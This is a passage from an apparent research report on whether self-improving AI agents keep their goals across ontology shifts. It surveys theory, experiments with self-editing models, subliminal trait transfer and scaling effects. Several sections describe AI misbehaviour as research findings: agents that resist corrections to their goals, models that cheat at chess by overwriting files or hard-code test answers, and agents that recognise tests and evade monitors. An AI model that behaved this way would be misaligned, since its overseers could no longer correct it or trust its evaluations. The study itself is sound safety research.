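The hedonistic column is for an agent that foresees how it will play. The hedonistic agent wrecks its goal on purpose, and the ignorant agent might do so by accident because it sees no difference between the options. Only the realistic agent has a reason to take the upgrade and refuse the harmful change. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches.

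Two assumptions made by Everitt and colleagues keep ontology shifts out of this result. First, the utility function takes the agent's actions and percepts as input, not the hidden state of the world, so it stays well defined whatever the agent comes to believe the world is made of. De Blanc had rejected goals of this kind. Second, the agent has one fixed rule for turning its history into predictions. It can change its policy or its utility function but not this rule. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in their framework, since a program that learns from experience is still following a single policy.

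*Model-based Utility Functions* comes closer to the full problem because Hibbard defines utility over a world model that the agent learns. He proves that the agent will not choose to modify its utility function. Everitt and colleagues object that his proof shows only that one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, and that others might not. But an ontology shift can remove the states that the utility function scores without changing the function itself, so a proof that the agent will keep the function does not show that the function will still apply after the shift.

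Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that goal preservation also has drawbacks. A realistic agent has a reason to block improvements to its utility function, as Hibbard also warned. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility, and so might never discover that its world model is wrong. Such an agent could avoid an ontological crisis because its ontology would never shift. An agent whose ontology did shift might resist rebinding its goal to the new concepts if it counted rebinding as a change of goal.

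### Judging successors with an outdated ontology

De Blanc's corridor shows why the rule "judge by your present goals" is not enough. Suppose an agent wants to stand in the third cell of what it believes is a four-cell corridor, then finds strong evidence that the corridor has five cells. It considers two successors, both starting at the left end. Successor A moves right twice and stays there. Successor B moves right until its sensor reads "right end", then takes one step back.

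To score a successor, a realistic agent needs a prediction of where that successor will end up and a utility for that place. The result depends on where it gets them:

| Model and goal | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old goal | 1 | 1 |
| New model, goal read as "third from the left" | 1 | 0 |
| New model, goal read as "next to the right end" | 0 | 1 |
| New model, goal translated by de Blanc's φ | 0.496 | 1 |

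Every outcome the old model predicts has a utility, but the predictions are wrong. It predicts that both successors stop in cell 3, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The new model correctly predicts that A stops in new cell 3 and B in new cell 4, but neither cell has a utility until the agent chooses how to translate its goal into the new model. Under each translation, the agent approves the successor built on that translation. It can't use its present goal to choose between the translations, because that goal is what needs translating.

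The agent could reduce this problem by building a successor that keeps both readings open and asks its programmers, provided it can still identify them. It could also look for a successor that does well on every reading, but no successor can fully satisfy readings that require someone to be in two cells at once. Both methods require the agent to notice that its goal has become ambiguous. An agent that still scored its successors with the old model would rate both candidates as perfect and have no reason to ask.

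### Trusting a successor's reasoning

Even if a goal keeps its meaning, the agent needs grounds for trusting a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that take an action only if a mathematical theory T proves that the action achieves the goal G. Such an agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule.

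The parent can't list in advance everything the successor will do, so it has to prove in general that whenever T proves that an action achieves G, the action does achieve G. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The parent then needs T to prove □φ → φ for every relevant statement φ. Löb's theorem (1955) prevents this, because T can prove □φ → φ only if it also proves φ. A theory that proved □φ → φ for every φ would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

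A parent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, but then each generation's theory must be weaker than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for work on the problem, states the aim more generally. A set of properties "tiles" if, when both predecessor and successor have them, no self-modification will change them.

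In the 2013 argument, the goal G is the same sentence for parent and successor. After an ontology shift, the successor's proofs would be about a different sentence, G′, so the parent would also have to prove that whatever achieves G′ achieves G. That would be a proof that its translation is correct, which is much more than the fitted maps in the network experiments provide.

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* doubted that safety research should start with this obstacle. The commenter preferred systems with a "fixed meta level", where the learning algorithm stays the same while what it learns becomes very powerful. Recent experiments on self-modification mostly have a fixed level of some kind, which greatly affects what they can show.

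### Models that rewrite their own prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It drafted a new one, tested it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft, and then either adopted the draft or declared that no further change was worthwhile. A model that adopted its draft also wrote a handover message to its successor. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

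The models were told to do whatever they liked, make themselves happier, or make themselves better. Each model had three runs per instruction, for a total of 54. The models declared themselves finished in 31 runs, most often when told to do whatever they liked (83% of runs) and least often when told to make themselves better (39%).

For five of the models, Stroganov also checked whether the changes made under the "better" instruction were improvements. He took a question the model had used in its own testing and generated fresh answers with the old prompt and the new one. The same model, running on the old prompt, then picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which. He counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

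| Model | Runs that stopped, of 9 | Drafts rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

This check is close to what a realistic agent does, since the current version judges its successor by its current standards. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do, and most of these models evidently didn't. In one round of Stroganov's 101-round run, GPT-4o announced a significant improvement after changing little more than headings and adjectives, such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded". GPT-5.1 adopted prompts that, in a blind comparison, it liked less than the ones they replaced. In the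 631 notes and justifications they wrote during these runs, the models never considered that an apparent improvement might be chance. An agent that can't tell which successors are bad can't protect its goals by rejecting them, though newer models may judge better than these six, which date from 2024 and 2025.

The results about values are only partly reassuring. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in at least five of each model's nine runs, usually from the first prompt onwards, and no model wrote itself a value that favoured deception or power-seeking. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped its language about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Sonnet once reduced its whole prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This prompt mentions neither helpfulness nor uncertainty, though Sonnet's own tests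 showed no loss of ability.

Stroganov measured what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved, so a model could have become less honest while keeping the word "honesty" in its prompt, or dropped the word without changing its behavior. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, each model's answers resembled its own final prompts more than those of any other model. The values seem to come from the weights, which the experiment never changed. That would be a simpler explanation for why the prompts kept returning to the same values.

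Gemini's runs fit this explanation. It was told to make itself happier, and it adopted one persona after another. As "the Weaver" it enjoyed tying ideas together, until it decided that a tapestry is dead because it doesn't grow, and became "the Gardener". An agent whose goals were in its prompt should have judged the Gardener by how well it would weave. Gemini apparently took its standard from either the instruction to become happier or its training.

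### Agents that edit their own values

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) studied agents that improve a program over many sessions. In each run, Claude Opus 5 had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, each starting from the code saved in the previous one. An instruction file gave the agent one of four short value statements, based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement or self-transcendence. The openness statement, for example, favoured bold changes over safe ones, and the conservation statement favoured proven methods. There were also two control groups, one with no value statement and one with irrelevant text of similar length.

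In the main experiments, the software restored the original values before every session. Across six tasks, agents with the openness values did better on average than agents without values, and those with the conservation values did worse. In a variation on one task, a programming contest problem about drawing a polygon, the agents could edit their values and carry the edits forward. Each mean below comes from ten runs:

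| Starting values | Mean score, values fixed | Mean score, values editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

Editing shrank the gap between the highest and lowest means from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant.

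These scores measure performance on a task, so their convergence doesn't show that the agents' values converged. On a preliminary reading, the edited statements had grown to several times their original length and become specific to the polygon problem. This practical advice could have brought the scores closer together by crowding out the original values, even if the agents never changed their views on boldness and caution.

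The study is also a limited test of goal preservation, because the values agents could edit were about how to work. The goal of scoring well was fixed, and a separate scorer measured it. Agents that rewrote "prefer proven methods" because it was lowering their scores were changing their methods to serve a goal they kept, as Omohundro's argument implies they would.

### Can a drift index detect a changed goal?

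In March 2026, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, proposed a way to monitor goals during self-improvement. A language model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, answered 189 questions in programming, mathematics and factual accuracy. After each answer, the system assessed the result and wrote a prompt asking for a better one, for up to 20 cycles. A "Goal Drift Index" compared each new answer with the first:

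GDI = 0.38 · semantic + 0.29 · distributional + 0.21 · structural + 0.12 · lexical.

The semantic part is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers. The other parts measure changes in the format, vocabulary and overall spread of recent answers. Sahoo and colleagues calibrated the weights against people's judgements of which answers had drifted, and set the alarm threshold at 0.44.

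Quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in factual accuracy, while the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36. Answers to the factual questions also included 170 rule violations, over half of them fabrications. The paper reports that 173 of the 189 tasks converged (91.5%), but elsewhere gives the rate as 27.5%. The experiment had no comparison run without the safeguards, so the results don't show that the safeguards kept drift low.

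A more basic problem is that the index measures how much answers have changed, not whether a goal has. It rises when a model corrects a wrong answer, but not when a model starts giving the same answers for a different reason. In the corridor, a change in the agent's report from "I am going to the third cell" to "I am going to the cell next to the end" would probably register as a small change of wording, although in a five-cell corridor the agent would end up in a different place.

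### Do these experiments contain an ontology shift?

They mostly don't. Their systems change prompts, code or answers and leave alone the trained network that contains the model of the world. The transfer experiments have the opposite gap:

| Experiment | What changes | Who chooses the change | Learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value transfer between networks | The whole network | The experimenter | Differs |
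| Stroganov | The system prompt | The model | Fixed |
| Liang and colleagues | Code, and in one variation the value statement | The agent | Fixed |
| Sahoo and colleagues | The prompt for the next answer | A set procedure | Fixed |

A new prompt can change how a model thinks, but it mainly changes which of its concepts the model uses, not which ones it has. When Stroganov told GPT-4o to make itself happier, its prompts went from "As an AI, I don't experience emotions" to not mentioning AI at all by the tenth round. This resembles a change of self-concept, and a reflective concept can matter a great deal to a goal. But clearing the prompt would bring back the old self-description, because the network that produced it hasn't changed.

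The nearest thing to an ontology shift is in the code that Liang and colleagues' agents wrote. On the polygon problem, every agent with fixed conservation values kept to a method that describes the shape as a row of columns, each with a top and a bottom. Every agent with fixed openness values ended up with a program that either describes the shape as a connected set of cells or finds it by cutting a network of cells in two. These are different ontologies for the same shape, and the agents chose between them deliberately. The change caused no problem because the contest scores the finished polygon, which is the same in either description. If the program had been given a goal such as "keep neighbouring columns at similar heights", the agent would have had to decide what that meant for a shape without columns.

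An inexpensive experiment would be to state a goal in terms of one data structure, give the agent a reason to replace that structure, and see how it restates the goal. The language model's internal world model would still be fixed, but the agent would have to translate a goal for itself, and its translation would affect what it built.

### How far AI already builds its successors

Companies change the learned world model when they train a new AI model, since the new model can differ from the old one in its weights, its architecture or both. The more AI contributes to this work, the closer the work comes to the self-improvement that the theory describes.

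Google DeepMind's statements in 2026 suggest that it is partway to recursive self-improvement. In August, its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, described the full version as a model independently redesigning its whole architecture and developing new models. Sekhon thought current technology was far from this, according to Bao Yilong (2026), reporting for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. He said companies already used models to help design parts of other models, and compared this to using steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines.

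Bao reported that Sekhon nevertheless thought recursive self-improvement would probably arrive within a few years. At the same event, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted it for 2027 or 2028. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that in late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that this involves AI systems helping researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next models. The lab released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people, and he said they would keep overseeing it.

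The August and November statements are compatible if AI is contributing a lot to work that people still direct. People, not the current model, decide which successor to keep, and this is what matters for ontology shifts. A model that writes training data can still influence what concepts its successor learns, even if it never compares two candidates. Hao and Ho's models did something similar in a hypothetical scenario, increasing the share of training examples that matched their own idea of "I".

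### Does deliberate choice only select among retrained networks?

A defender of the network experiments can reply that this contrast is exaggerated. However an agent chooses its next version, that version will probably be a trained network, and training will determine its representations, so the agent only selects from what training produces. If researchers learn how concepts change when someone retrains a network, they also learn what options the agent has. Everitt and colleagues' framework gives this reply some support because it treats learning and self-modification as separate processes.

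I would put more weight on the reply if selection were neutral, but selection can greatly change the outcome. Suppose each retraining has a 5% chance of moving the boundary of some concept in the agent's goal. Over 20 generations without selection, the chance of at least one shift is 64%. If the agent instead tests each candidate for shifts, catches four out of five of them, and retrains until a candidate passes, the chance falls to 19%.

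In the third case, the agent trains ten candidates in each generation, discards those that fail the test, and keeps the highest-scoring one that remains. If the shifts that the test misses also raise the score, as they would if a hospital system came to count ventilated patients as cured, the chance of at least one shift rises to 87%. Retraining has the same 5% chance of moving the concept in all three cases, so an experimenter who measured only that chance would not know whether the agent's choices would make the goal more or less safe.

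An agent can also influence what training produces. It might add a penalty for losing an old concept, or train its successor on thousands of borderline cases it had already settled. It could also use the experimenters' own methods to map its goal into each candidate successor. Experiments on two networks that nobody trained to be compatible might therefore underestimate how well an agent's concepts would translate, because the agent would be working to keep them translatable.

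The reply therefore seems only partly right. Network experiments can estimate how often retraining disturbs a concept, and any agent that retrains itself will face those disturbances. But the experiments can't show which disturbances the agent would notice, or which of those it would count as improvements.

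## What can a network result tell us about an agent?

Transferring a concept between two frozen networks is easier than preserving a goal in an agent that rewrites itself, because the experimenter chooses the inputs, fits the map between them and already knows the right answer. On this view, network experiments are mainly useful for ruling out methods of transferring values, since a method that fails even under these conditions would probably fail in an agent too, while one that succeeds may still fail there.

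Failing a network test could change our estimate of a method much more than passing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we give a method a 30% chance of working in agents. A method that works in agents would pass the network test 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would still pass 70% of the time. A pass then raises our estimate from 30% to 37%, while a failure lowers it to 7%.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect bad methods to pass often. Two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, so they may behave differently on new inputs. A good score on the shared inputs therefore doesn't show what will happen on other inputs, as in the example of the ripe green tomato.

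The objection to this asymmetry is that a small network may fail only because it is weak. A network that has never formed a concept of sincerity can't receive one, however good the method. Suppose that methods that work in agents therefore pass only 50% of the time, and the others pass 40% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that a method works in agents from 30% to 35%, and a failure lowers it to 26%, so we learn little either way. An experimenter can partly guard against this by checking whether the receiving network can learn the concept directly from labelled examples. If it can, a failed transfer is more likely to be due to the method.

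### Subliminal learning in a digit classifier

Researchers have studied one kind of value transfer in both a tiny network and large language models, which makes it a fair test of the inference from networks to agents. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues took a language model that preferred owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning, found a version of it in a small classifier of handwritten digits, and proved a theorem to explain it. The effect appeared mainly when the two models came from the same starting model.

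Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the classifier experiment 100 times. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts with the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to copy the teacher's three extra outputs, training only on images of random noise, without digits or labels. The students still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

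*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which sharing the teacher's initial weights was essential. Students that shared them reached 75% accuracy, while students with different initial weights reached 9.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

The theorem explains why. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights from the shared start by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that records how much each extra output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's extra outputs then change by about Jd, and a student that tries to close this gap takes a first step of

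s = η · JᵀJd,

where η is the student's learning rate. To see whether the student moves the same way as the teacher, we multiply the two movements together:

d · s = η · ‖Jd‖².

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher moved only one small step towards better digit classification, the student's step either improves classification too or leaves it unchanged.

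For example, if training moves a teacher network's two weights by (3, 1), an extra output equal to the first weight minus the second rises by 2. With η = 0.1, a student that starts from the same weights and learns to match this output moves by (0.2, −0.2). Its second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product of the two movements is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so on balance the student still follows the teacher. This product is positive because it equals η times the square of the output's change, 0.1 × 2². If the student starts from other weights, the gap between the outputs mostly reflects the different starts, so the product no longer contains a square and can have either sign.

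*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem guarantees only the student's first update, whereas real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured what happens later. The direction that copied the extra outputs was almost at right angles to the direction that improved digit classification, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but it still improved classification on 78% of steps. When they removed the small shared component from each step, the student copied the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, so this small, persistent alignment had produced all of the improvement on digits.

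### Did the classifier predict what language models do?

The theorem applies to any network, provided the teacher and student have the same architecture and initial weights. Language models at first seemed to fit it well. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on numbers generated by a copy that preferred cats. The student then named cats as its favourite animal in 91% of answers, up from 3% before training.

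In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a skill instead of a preference. They had a teacher model that was good at counting letters answer unrelated instructions. A student built on the same Qwen model as the teacher improved from 27% to 60% at letter counting after training on those answers. A student built on a Nemotron model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. Nemotron was able to learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised it to 81%.

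Dubiński and colleagues also used a test in which a model plays chess against a computer program that it can beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the file that holds the position. They steered a teacher model to cheat and trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for controls trained on other numbers. A trait passed through data that contained no goals therefore changed what an agent did, although teacher and student were again copies of one model.

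However, the mechanism in language models is apparently different. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher mostly like a single steering vector, and that the student learns a closely aligned one. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. The vector makes a model favour cats, but it also shifts the model's choice of numbers in an arbitrary way specific to that model. Another model's numbers would shift differently, so that model can't recover the preference from the teacher's numbers. This account doesn't explain the digit classifier. The effect also isn't very robust in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it weakens or vanishes when the model's system prompt differs between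 training and testing.

The need for a shared start turned out not to be strict either. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students on number sequences under many settings. For each kind of pair, they counted the students that named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than every control student did. The first four rows are for Pythia models:

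| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is well above chance, so the trait does transfer between independently trained models. But the transfer is weak, and the medians exclude the many students that didn't beat the controls. The drop was smaller within the OLMo family, where the median gain fell from 9.6 points for the same model to 2.5 for models with different initial weights and training text.

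When the student could copy the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, transfer between different models was much more common and worked for 26 of 30 pairs. Part of the reason is that a teacher with a preference for bears gives slightly higher probabilities to animal words, even in text that contains none. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal words from the probabilities the student copied, transfer from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million almost disappeared. The information that transferred easily was in a vocabulary both models shared, which is a common reference point like de Blanc's sensor readings.

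Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data, occurs in both a digit classifier and language models, and in both it helps if the student and teacher share a starting point. This is evidence that the effect does not depend on architecture. The evidence against this is that the trait passes strongly mainly when the student is nearly a copy of the teacher. Two such models already share an ontology, so subliminal learning is strongest where there is no ontology shift. For a self-improving agent, this suggests that a successor made by fine-tuning could inherit traits that nobody intended to pass on, while a successor trained from scratch would lose most of them.

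The classifier's record as a stand-in is therefore mixed. Its results correctly indicated that a shared starting point matters, but treating them as a law would have wrongly ruled out transfer between different models. The classifier also gave a false negative about liminal training, a remedy that keeps the student close to its original behaviour early on. Liminal training had suppressed subliminal learning in small language models, but in the classifier it lowered accuracy on digits only from 55% to 49%. Weakness in the classifier does not explain this difference.

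### Findings that change with size

Some researchers trust successes more than they should if the asymmetry argument is right. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring leading AI companies to release small versions of their models, argues that safety measures found in small models reliably work in much larger ones. One of its main examples is the work of Oozeer and colleagues, who planted the same fault in both models before transferring the remedy between them.

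*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides a counterexample. Africa and Mani first trained models to misbehave, for example by hard-coding the answers to a programming test. They then applied seven training methods that make a model agree with itself across different samples or wordings. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the methods reduced this kind of cheating in 58% of runs. In models with 70 billion parameters, they reduced it in none, and cheating rose by 23% on average. Another kind of misbehaviour, broadly harmful advice learned from a narrow set of bad examples, fell at both sizes.

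This is suggestive but not decisive. The 70-billion-parameter results come from a single run of each combination, and 58% was only a modest success to begin with. (Africa and Mani also tried to include subliminal learning among their misbehaviours but dropped it, because they couldn't produce it reliably across models.)

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) reports a similar reversal in the relationship between benchmark scores for commonsense reasoning and truthfulness. Across eight Pythia models, those with higher reasoning scores had lower truthfulness scores, with a correlation of −0.989. Among larger models from several families, the two scores rose together. The Phi and Qwen3 families, which had more carefully selected training data, showed no conflict between the two at any size, so parameter count alone doesn't explain the change.

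*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models that repeatedly train on their own outputs. After this training, harmful behaviour increased more in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly safer at first, so a researcher who tested only that model might have judged the procedure harmless. The smallest models also complied with more harmful requests before training, which left less room for an increase.

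Canale, in a framework for measuring such trends, shows how they can mislead even a careful researcher. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, considers the effort needed to keep a risk below a fixed level as models grow. Suppose this effort has two sources, and that for a model N times the size of the smallest it is

effort = 10 · N^0.5 + 0.1 · N^1.5.

Between the smallest model and one ten times larger, the total effort grows roughly as N to the power 0.5 or 0.6, so the problem seems to get easier relative to the model's size, because the second source of effort is still too small to notice. At 100 times the original size, the two sources are equal and the exponent is 1. At 10,000 times, the exponent is about 1.5, and the effort grows faster than the model. Canale proves that whenever effort is a sum of this kind, measurements on small models underestimate the exponent for larger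 ones.

The amount of training data can also change which concept a network learns. In the Bayesian theory that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on, learning favours the solution with the lowest value of n·ℓ + λ·log n, where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the solution's average error and λ is its complexity. Suppose a crude version of a concept has an average error 0.02 higher than the correct version but a complexity 40 lower. With 1,000 examples, the crude version's higher error adds 20 to its value and its lower complexity subtracts 276, so learning favours the crude version. The correct version has the lower value only above about 20,000 examples. Ordinary training follows this theory only approximately, but a small experiment and a large one could end with different concepts from the same source of data.

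None of this gives a general rule for correcting small-scale results. Canale's survey of earlier work lists some risks that grow with model size and others that shrink. For example, backdoors were hardest to remove from the largest models, but larger models were better calibrated.

### What each kind of stand-in reproduces

An ontology shift in a self-improving agent has more parts than size. The main kinds of stand-in compare as follows on the five features from the start of the report:

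| Stand-in | Change in representation | What carries the value | Capability gap | Agent translates its own goal | Agent acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built models, such as the corridor | Yes, by design | A utility function | Negligible | No | Only on paper |
| Vision networks | Yes, between two networks | A label or score | Usually small | No | No |
| Language models | Yes, between two networks | A probe or steering vector | Up to ninefold in size for mapped values, far more when a weak model labels data for a strong one | No | Rarely |
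| Maze agents | Slight, through retraining | A learned preference | None | No, training settles it | Yes |
| Self-editing language agents | No, the weights stay fixed | A written goal or value statement | None or small | Partly | Yes |

In the first three rows, the representation changes, but there is no agent to deal with the change. In the last two, an agent acts, but its model of the world hardly changes. Recursive self-distillation is slightly closer to an ontology shift in a self-improving agent, because the model's outputs alter its own weights, but a fixed procedure determines how.

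Combining the rows wouldn't fill the gaps, because the danger comes from an agent acting on a wrong translation, and no row includes both an agent and a wrong translation.

Stand-ins in the same row can also differ. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools for reading a model's internal activity still found the quirk easily in some models and hardly at all in others, depending on the training method. Models that had acquired the quirk by imitating a different model were generally the hardest to read. If models can behave alike but differ internally, an experiment that trains a value into a network may partly measure the effect of the training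 method.

### A study that would test the inference

Researchers could test whether network results predict what happens in agents. They would choose a large set of concepts, including predictive ones such as "diamond" and reflective ones such as "easy to understand". They would transfer each concept between networks, score the transfer on borderline cases, and publish a prediction of which concepts will survive in an agent.

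Next, the researchers would give contained agents goals stated in terms of these concepts and a reason to replace their model of the world. The agents would have to choose how to restate their goals. Afterwards, the researchers would put each agent in situations where following the original concept would lead to different actions from following its near neighbours, as Brown and Young did with colours and shapes. They would count a concept as surviving if the agent acts on it correctly in clear cases and asks about unclear ones. Where people disagree, there is no correct answer, so the researchers should settle in advance which cases are clear.

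Suppose the networks predict that 40 of 60 concepts will survive, and 30 of those 40 do, along with 8 of the other 20. The difference between the two survival rates, 75% and 40%, suggests that the prediction is useful, but with so few concepts the 95% margin of error on that 35-point difference is about 25 points either way. With 240 concepts, it would be about 13. The predictions should also be more accurate than a simple rule, such as guessing that common words survive and rare ones don't.

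Canale's protocol would be a good model, because it fixes the measurements and decision rules before the experiment. He ran a reduced version on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and studied four risks. Under the rules, the results for two of them, sycophancy and a planted backdoor, were inconclusive. Without rules fixed in advance, he could easily have reported a trend. He also found that the effort to correct risky statements grew as N^0.48 overall, but the exponent rose towards 1 among the larger models, much as he warns in his theory.

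The study should also vary how the researchers train the networks, given the results of Szablewski and colleagues. It should check that planting a concept hasn't left the network in an unnatural state. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measuring how natural a model's internal activity looks after such training. The researchers should also set aside their most capable agents and predict their results from those of weaker agents. This would test whether predictions hold across a capability gap, though only up to the largest gap the researchers can safely create.

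### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike an image classifier, an agent may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Earlier work that Canale cites found that more capable language models are better at telling tests from real use. AI developers have also reported signs that their models recognized they were being evaluated. Models might also become better at evading monitors that read their reasoning, which would make this recognition harder to detect.

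If the agents can recognise tests, the validation study could make network experiments look less predictive than they are. Suppose the agents recognise 80% of the tests and do what the researchers want whenever they recognise one. Only about 4 of the 22 concepts that didn't survive would then appear to have failed. The apparent survival rate would be 95% for concepts that the networks predicted would survive and 88% for the rest, so the difference would shrink from 35 points to 7. The researchers might conclude that network experiments predict almost nothing, because the agents had hidden most of the failures.

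Failures would remain informative, since an agent that acts on the wrong concept when it knows people are watching would probably also do so when it thinks they aren't. Successes would need more support, because the agent might be behaving well only because it recognises the test. Researchers could look for signs of this recognition in the agent's internal activity and analyse the runs that show them separately. They could also observe agents during ordinary work, which is more realistic, but mistakes there would have real consequences.

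### What a prohibition would leave to study

The other obstacle is legal. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He defines these as independence of action, breadth of scope and competence at cognitive tasks. Systems without the full combination could remain available as tools, with oversight in proportion to their risk. If a law prohibited only the triple combination, it would probably treat the experiments in this way:

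| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Low | Low | High at one task | Lawful |
| AlphaZero | High within a game | Low | Superhuman at one task | Lawful |
| Maze agent | High within a maze | Low | Low | Lawful |
| Language model that only answers questions | Low | High | High | Lawful, within limits on computing power |
| Self-editing language agent | High | High | Varies | Lawful only if its abilities stay limited |
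| Self-improving general agent | High | High | High | Prohibited |

Aguirre also wants hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, which could rule out the largest language models even if they never act on their own. Some people favour a ban based on what researchers intend to build. Such a ban might allow a self-editing agent in a safety study but forbid the same agent in a company's product plan.

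Most of the experiments that would clearly remain lawful involve either no agent that translates its own goal or an agent too narrow to have much of a goal to translate. Researchers could still use them to make predictions about general agents, but would have no such agents to test the predictions on. Aguirre would allow more powerful systems later, once people have the scientific understanding to build them safely. That understanding includes knowing whether goals survive an ontology shift, but a strict prohibition would remove the systems on which researchers could test this.

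Researchers could partly get around this in two ways. They could run the validation study on existing agents before a prohibition takes effect, and keep the results as a guide to how far to trust network experiments. Or they could use agents that are autonomous and highly capable in only one domain. For example, a chess program could start with a goal stated in human terms, such as keeping its king safe, and then retrain itself until its concepts went well beyond those of its designers. This self-improving agent would go through something like an ontology shift, and it would remain lawful because it could only play chess. But because its knowledge would also be limited to chess, it couldn't show how an agent reinterprets a goal in light of everything else it knows.
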